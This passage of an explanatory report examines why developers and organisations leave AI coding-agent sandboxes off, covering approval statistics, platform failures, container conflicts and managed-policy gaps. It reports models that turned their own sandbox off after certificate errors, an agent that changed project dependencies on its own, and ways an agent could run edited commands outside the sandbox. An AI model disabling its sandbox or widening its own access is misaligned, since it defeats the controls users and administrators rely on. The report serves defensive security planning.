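"Supported platforms" leaves out computers that couldn't run the sandbox, such as Windows machines without WSL2. Including them would lower the share. Haugland doesn't define a request. If it means a message from the user, one request may lead to dozens of commands, and some of those may have run outside the sandbox after an approval. Cursor had introduced the sandbox gradually over the previous three months, so some of the other two-thirds of requests may have come from people who didn't have it yet.

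The share of requests that run sandboxed can't show how many organisations are protected. If one of ten companies makes a third of all requests and sandboxes every one, while the other nine never use the sandbox, a third of requests are sandboxed but only one company is protected. If each company instead sandboxes a third of its requests, the share is the same but no company is fully protected. According to Cursor's public statistics, the most active 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks, so a share of requests may mostly reflect what heavy users do.

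The figure also predates Cursor's current default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that by 23 June the documentation listed Auto-review as the default mode and no longer mentioned the older "Allowlist (with Sandbox)" mode. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, tool calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other calls run in the sandbox if they can, and the rest go to a classifier. The sandboxed share has probably risen since February, but Cursor's statistics, updated in November 2026, don't include that share.

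Even a new figure might not show what users had chosen. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, Cursor's approval card has a box, ticked by default, that switches users to Auto-review if they click "Run" without unticking it. The user who started the thread had thought Cursor kept losing their preference.

### Counts of auto-approve and allow rules

Anthropic has published more about how often Claude Code users skip approval prompts than about how often they use the sandbox. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic says experienced users auto-approve roughly twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more. This may be a reasonable way to supervise an agent if the user notices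 problems in time.

The increase has another possible explanation besides growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code initially asks users to approve each action. Some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the start and only later found the setting that allows this.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts by August 2026. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These figures don't show how many sessions were unprotected, because a developer may bypass prompts inside a container or a virtual machine. For sandbox users, a rule that allows a command can also allow its retry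 outside the sandbox.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 22.2% let Claude delete files with `rm` without asking, 21.3% allowed any `curl` command and 14.5% allowed any Python script. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. As with the OpenClaw files, people who publish their settings may not be typical, and one developer may have published several files.

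UpGuard counted permission rules, not sandbox use, but it collected `settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code also saves a user's `/sandbox` choice for a project. Someone could search a newer collection of these files for the sandbox setting, but this would miss sandboxes turned on through personal or company-wide settings.

### Whether fewer prompts make a sandbox easier to use

Fewer prompts help someone who would otherwise answer all of them. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Broad allow rules also reduce prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that they silently widen what the agent can do. A correctly configured sandbox keeps the agent's access limited.

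The remaining prompts come from work the sandbox blocks, most often because a command needs the internet. In the OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user if a person had to approve them. At that rate, an agent that ran 300 commands would stop about 22 times. If the stops were spread at random, a run of 10 actions would have a 47% chance of finishing without one, and a run of 100 would have almost no chance. Blocked commands probably come in clusters, which would make the real odds better. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that the ratios depend on the work and the configuration. But a developer who leaves an agent running overnight needs it not to stop at all, and it can still stop even with 84% fewer prompts.

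How much a sandbox reduces approval prompts also depends on the user's previous approval settings. Someone who already auto-approves everything has no prompts to remove, and a sandbox may add some unless blocked commands can rerun outside it without approval.

Fewer prompts could lead users to read each one more carefully, and the higher refusal rate early in Anthropic's test gives this some support. But three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. That makes sense for commands that stay inside the sandbox, but not for requests to leave it, which are most of the prompts that remain. Researchers could test how carefully users read these requests by planting dangerous ones in sandboxed sessions, where prompts are rare.

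Automated reviewers now answer many of these requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 of the 720 reached the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026 most of the tokens used in Codex's desktop app at OpenAI came from sessions with this automatic review. Cursor says about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode have at least one interruption. Both modes still use a sandbox.

Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, lets users avoid most prompts without turning on the sandbox. Anthropic measured the sandbox's 84% reduction in prompts against a version that asked about most commands, so the sandbox would probably remove far fewer prompts for auto mode users. It would still add protection, because auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's test.

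## Accounts from users and organisations: why the sandbox stays off

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many organisations use a workspace sandbox or why the others don't. The closest ones cover AI governance in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports on a survey of 831 software engineers and operations staff, which a research firm ran for the security company Black Duck in March 2026. Of these, 97% used AI coding assistants, but only 30% had a "fully governed" approach to overseeing them, and a company could have such an approach without sandboxing any commands.

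Other surveys have the same gap. In Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026), 57% of respondents reported automated enforcement and 38% relied mainly on manual review. Automated enforcement could equally mean a sandbox or a program that scans finished code. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 650 security leaders said they could see where their companies used AI, yet 59% had confirmed or suspected unapproved use. Black Duck, Salt Security and ArmorCode all sell security products, so they have some interest in finding security gaps.

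That leaves product documentation and first-hand complaints, many of them from Cursor's user forum. A forum thread can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong. These sources also reveal obstacles more clearly than motives, so the table rates the two separately:

| Proposed reason | Does the obstacle exist? | Does it keep sandboxes off? |
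|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched on an opt-in feature | Documented | Plausible |
| The operating system is unsupported | Documented | Documented |
| Packages or kernel features are missing | Documented | Documented |
| The sandbox fails or loses strength in a container | Documented | Documented in individual cases |
| Ordinary tools or services stop working | Documented | Documented in individual cases |
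| Administrators can't see which settings are in force | Documented at one organisation | Untested |
| Other isolation or automated review seems sufficient | Documented | Plausible |

### An option that nobody switched on

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so developers work without it unless they turn it on. The documentation can't show whether those who leave it off never heard of `/sandbox`, forgot about it, or tried it and gave up.

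Some companies could not turn on a sandbox. When Cursor 2.0 introduced its sandbox on macOS, Team and Enterprise customers did not have it yet, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. Some models did not support sandboxing either, so Cursor used its older allowlist with them.

Public configuration files offer some indirect evidence that people leave the defaults alone. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that developers had committed 58% of agent configuration files once and never revised them, though some of those files may not have needed revision. Only 31 of 6,145 files (0.5%) set any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated build jobs. According to the paper, the program used to detect these limits was fragile. Permission rules are also not the same as a sandbox.

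A company that makes a coding agent could test whether inaction explains the low use by turning the sandbox on for a random half of its new users. If most of them left it on, inaction would explain much of the low use. If many switched it off within a week, the obstacles below would be a better explanation.

### When the sandbox cannot start

An unsupported operating system or a missing package stops the sandbox from starting, and products differ in what they do next:

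| Product | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs commands without the sandbox, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on |
| Codex | Warns at start-up; on WSL1, rejects commands that need the sandbox |
| Cursor | Shows a message and uses the allowlist for the session |
| Google's Antigravity | Stops commands with an error, according to one Windows user |

Claude Code users on native Windows work without the sandbox by default. Anthropic's June documentation mentioned a warning, but the newer version says only that commands run without sandboxing. The usual permission rules still apply, so users in manual mode still get prompts. But a user who has turned off prompts because they trust the sandbox has neither prompts nor a sandbox.

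Antigravity's behaviour is safer but harder to use. In *[Bug] Error executing cascade step*, a user describes running commands by hand for a month and giving the results back to the agent, because sandboxing was not supported on Windows. The user wanted a workaround, and the quickest one for a sandbox that blocks everything is to turn it off.

When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor runs allowlisted commands with the developer's full rights and asks before running any others. Several Mac users report this fallback in *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a thread from early 2026. For some, the sandbox seemed to work in the editor but not in Cursor's command-line agent. An update solved the problem for one user. Another still saw the message after updating, but it disappeared when they restarted the terminal program.

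That user didn't trust the result and asked the agent to write a file in the home directory, outside the workspace. Cursor offered to run the command in the sandbox, the user accepted, and the file appeared. No one in the thread explains why. It may have been a bug, or the button may have granted more access than its label suggested.

Anthropic recommends much the same test for Claude Code, which is to ask Claude to create a file in the home directory with `touch`. A command the user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so running `touch` there doesn't show whether the sandbox works.

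Getting the sandbox to work may require an administrator. On Ubuntu, users can exempt bubblewrap alone from the restriction on user namespaces, but OpenAI also gives a one-line command that lifts the restriction for every program on the computer, which a security team could reasonably refuse. Codex's Windows sandbox also needs administrator approval during set-up, so a developer with a locked-down company laptop may have to wait for the IT department.

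### A sandbox inside a container

A dev container is a container built from files in the project, so that everyone on the team has the same tools. In *Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options*, a Cursor user had no sandbox option in the menu, although colleagues with the same container definition did. A Cursor employee explained that Cursor runs a quick test when it starts and hides the option if the test fails. The sandbox needs namespaces, and Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the system calls that create them.

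The user could restore the option by switching off Docker's filter. The employee considered this generally acceptable for a dev container, but said that it removed more protection than necessary and that a custom filter could allow only the required calls. The user later found that the colleague's container, unlike the user's, had an add-on for running Docker inside it and appeared to have extra privileges on the host. Either change would weaken the isolation between the container and the computer in order to allow a sandbox inside the container. The thread ends with the user asking Cursor for a ready-made filter, which would help teams in regulated industries.

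Even if the sandbox starts, it may not work. Another user, in *Sandbox in Dev Container*, wanted the agent to run Maven, a build tool for Java. Sandboxed commands could create files in the workspace but couldn't write to them, so every build failed. The same commands worked in `/tmp`.

Cursor first blamed a mismatch in file ownership and called it a known limitation. The user's further tests suggested a different cause, the file system through which Docker Desktop shares a Mac's folders with containers. The sandbox's log listed the workspace as writable, so the user had no obvious setting to correct. One of Cursor's two suggestions was to keep running the builds outside the sandbox.

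NVIDIA's AI Workbench gives each project its own container. Its documentation, *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench*, warns that an agent's sandbox may silently fail to start inside that container, so NVIDIA tells users to rely on the container and treat the agent's sandbox as an extra.

### Tools and services that break

Developers also complain that sandboxes block things other than network access that their tools need. In *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, a user describes trying Cursor's Auto-review mode on a project whose tools were in Docker containers. The sandboxed agent couldn't reach the containers, so it used whatever tools it found on the computer. Their versions were different, and the agent tried to change the project's dependencies to match them.

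In this case, the sandbox caused damage as well as delay. Cursor replied that no setting gives the sandbox access to Docker, and advised the user to go back to running commands on the computer with an allowlist. The advice is reasonable, since access to Docker's socket would largely defeat the sandbox, but it means developers with Docker-based projects have to choose between the sandbox and Docker.

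Anthropic's documentation lists similar failures in Claude Code:

| Tool | Problem in the sandbox | Remedy | Does the sandbox still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docker` | Incompatible | Exclude it from the sandbox | No |
| `jest`, a test runner | May hang because its file watcher is incompatible | Run `jest --no-watchman` | Yes |
| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | May fail to verify certificates | Exclude them | No |
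| `git push` over SSH on macOS | Fails even if the host is allowed | Switch to HTTPS | Yes |
| `git merge`, when it must replace a protected file | Cannot replace the file | Run it outside the sandbox | No |

Excluding a command from the sandbox can be hard to get right. If a developer excludes `docker compose *`, the line `npm ci && docker compose build` still runs in the sandbox, because the exclusion has to cover every command on the line. A script that calls Docker also stays in the sandbox. When the exclusion works, it may allow too much, because Claude can edit the file that defines what `docker compose` runs and then run the command with the developer's full rights.

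The clearest reason a user gives for refusing a sandbox is reliance on private services. In *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, one person writes that sandboxing "isn't an option for us" because their packages are on private servers and they don't want to give Cursor the credentials. Another complains that agents try a command in the sandbox, fail and then ask for permission, and that sandboxed and ordinary commands look identical on screen. Cursor had removed the separate allowlist option from the main menu, but these users found they could still avoid the sandbox through a setting called "Legacy Terminal Tool".

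The user in *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode* had allowlisted several command-line tools, but some still failed in the sandbox with certificate errors. The more capable models worked out what was wrong, said they were turning the sandbox off, and succeeded. After this happens a few times, a developer could easily conclude that the sandbox is just a nuisance.

Long delays can have the same effect. In *Documentation feedback*, a developer evaluating Cursor for a company reports that `whoami`, which prints a user name, took several hundred seconds to run in a repository with tens of thousands of files. Removing the pattern `*.env` from `.cursorignore` made it almost instant. A search for matching files would explain this, but Cursor couldn't reproduce the delay. The developer then built a test project with several hundred thousand empty files, where `whoami` took between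 15 seconds and almost a minute, with no clear connection to the patterns. The cause is uncertain, but the delay is thousands of times longer than the few milliseconds that process-level sandboxes added in small tests.

### What administrators can see

Companies need to know whether the policy they set applies on their developers' machines. *Auto-Run in Sandbox config disappeared in clients* describes an organisation whose settings page allowed commands to run automatically in the sandbox. One afternoon, the option vanished from every developer's copy of Cursor, although the audit log showed no changes to the settings. Saving the same settings again brought the option back.

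The failure stopped commands from running automatically at all, which was inconvenient for the developers but did not leave them less protected. The interruption also made the failure easy to notice. If commands had instead run outside the sandbox without extra prompts, the organisation might not have found out.

An older thread, *Auto-Run Org-Wide settings do not save*, describes an administrator who tried to turn off automatic running for a whole organisation. The server accepted the change, but the setting was still on when the page reloaded. This happened in a version from July 2025, before Cursor had a sandbox, so the thread is more relevant to the administration page than to sandboxing.

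Smaller companies may have no central control. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, MacDonald asked how to stop his developers' agents from running commands. Cursor replied that each developer could choose "Ask Every Time", but that only the Enterprise plan let administrators enforce it. He answered that small and medium-sized companies need such controls too.

Unclear documentation can delay a company's approval. The developer who reported the slow `whoami` also noticed that Cursor's documentation said terminal commands could read files listed in `.cursorignore`, but the sandbox blocked them. Cursor explained that the block applies only to commands in the sandbox and proposed a clearer sentence. The developer was largely satisfied, but still wanted a short official list of what the sandbox guarantees, because a security department can't easily approve a product based on forum replies.

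None of these people says that their organisation rejected a sandbox because administrators couldn't see its status, so that explanation remains untested.

### Requiring the sandbox across an organisation

An administrator has more to decide than whether the sandbox is on. OpenAI's account of how its own staff use Codex, from May 2026, covers most of these decisions, and Claude Code's managed settings offer rough equivalents:

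| Decision | OpenAI's rules for its staff | Claude Code's managed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted modes | `read-only` and `workspace-write` | `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` |
| Writable directories | `~/development`, besides the workspace | `allowWrite` |
| Domains | Allowed and blocked lists, with approval for other hosts | `allowedDomains`, which `allowManagedDomainsOnly` can lock |
| Exceptions | Narrow rules, such as one for `gh pr view` | `excludedCommands` |
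| Logs | Prompts, approvals, results and network decisions | Network requests, if the company runs its own proxy |
| Rollout | By team, user group or environment | By operating system, or to everyone at once |

At OpenAI, `requirements.toml` lists the permitted sandbox modes, and users can't override it. Leaving `danger-full-access` off the list prevents developers from switching the sandbox off entirely, although the exceptions still let some commands run outside it.

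The writable directory is broad. Many developers keep all their projects in one folder, and making `~/development` writable avoids a prompt whenever a task involves two of them. But it also lets an agent working on one project damage all the others. Codex's documented protection for `.git` covers only the top level of each writable directory, so it may not protect the other projects' Git hooks.

OpenAI uses the logs partly to improve the policy, checking how often the network limits block a command or cause an approval prompt, and where the rollout still needs work. When security software flags something odd on an employee's computer, an AI system reads the Codex logs to find out what the user asked for, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI's own example records the text of users' prompts, but its sample file for customers leaves that off. Prompts can contain confidential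 material, so a company should decide deliberately whether to record them.

The account omits how many employees the rules cover, how many exceptions they needed and how much work was blocked. It shows that a large software company can run agents this way, but OpenAI also makes Codex, so it can fix problems its staff run into.

#### Gaps in Codex's central policy

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how other companies can set such requirements, either from OpenAI's servers or through files on each computer. Codex applies the server version on what OpenAI calls a best-effort basis:

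1. Codex looks for a valid saved copy of the company's requirements on the computer.
2. If there is none, it tries to download them.
3. If the download also fails, Codex starts without them.

A new laptop with a bad connection could therefore run Codex without the company's limits. An administrator can guard against this by also installing a `requirements.toml` file on each computer, since Codex combines requirements from several places.

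Group policies can also leave settings unenforced. If a developer belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching policy and doesn't fill in missing settings from the second. Suppose the policy for contractors limits the sandbox modes and the one for the payments team requires approvals. A contractor on the payments team gets only the policy that comes first.

On native Windows, a company's list of files that Codex may not read applies to Codex's own file tools but not to the shell commands it runs. An administrator who has forbidden access to `~/.ssh` might not realise that a sandboxed command can still read it.

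#### Gaps in Claude Code's managed settings

Anthropic's basic configuration for requiring the sandbox is short:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

These settings turn the sandbox on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and prevent Claude from retrying blocked commands outside it. Sending this configuration to every computer would stop Claude Code from starting on native Windows. Anthropic suggests sending it only to Macs and Linux machines, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

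The administrator then has to supply the exceptions. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code under this configuration ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox. This stops a hostile repository from exempting its own script, but it also disables legitimate exceptions a team has stored with its code. Somebody has to find these and move them to the managed settings before the rollout, or builds will fail. Individual developers can still add exceptions in their personal settings.

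Once an administrator routes sandboxed commands through a custom proxy, Claude Code's own domain lists and approval prompts stop applying to that traffic. A proxy installed only to log requests would therefore let all of them through unless it had its own filter.

### Teams that rely on something else

A team can leave the workspace sandbox off and still isolate its agents. Cloud sessions that company members start in GitHub's Copilot always run in a sandbox on a remote machine, and GitHub's *Managing cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise* explains that nobody can opt out of the sandbox separately. Docker's sandbox starts Cursor with approval prompts off by default, because the isolation is outside the agent. Someone who looked only at Cursor's settings in that setup would see an agent with almost no restrictions, even though it is isolated.

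Few developers can do everything in such an environment. Code with Andrea's *How to Safely Run AI Agents Like Cursor and Claude Code* recommends a container for long unattended tasks, package updates and research on untrusted websites, but describes running the finished app and testing its interface on the Mac itself, where the iPhone simulator is. Work with USB devices or unusual hardware would probably be even harder to move. An agent used for those jobs runs directly on the developer's own computer, where a workspace sandbox would help.

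Others may reasonably decide that their risk doesn't justify a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* recommends operating-system sandboxing for company-wide, shared or automated use, and a choice of approval modes for a tool that one developer supervises. But approval modes depend on the developer reading the approval requests, and Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that many don't.

Automated review avoids that weakness. Anthropic made it the default on several plans while leaving the sandbox off, so the company presumably considers it adequate for many users. OpenAI's staff also use automated review, but only for requests that go beyond the sandbox. No organisation seems to have published an account of choosing review alone after comparing it with review plus a sandbox, so it isn't clear how often this is a considered decision.

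Some people don't want the agent to run anything unsupervised. The user who started the thread about Cursor's missing allowlist option objected on principle to a model executing code on its own, "sandboxed or not", and wanted to choose which commands to permit. A sandbox that removes most approval prompts takes away the control this user wanted.
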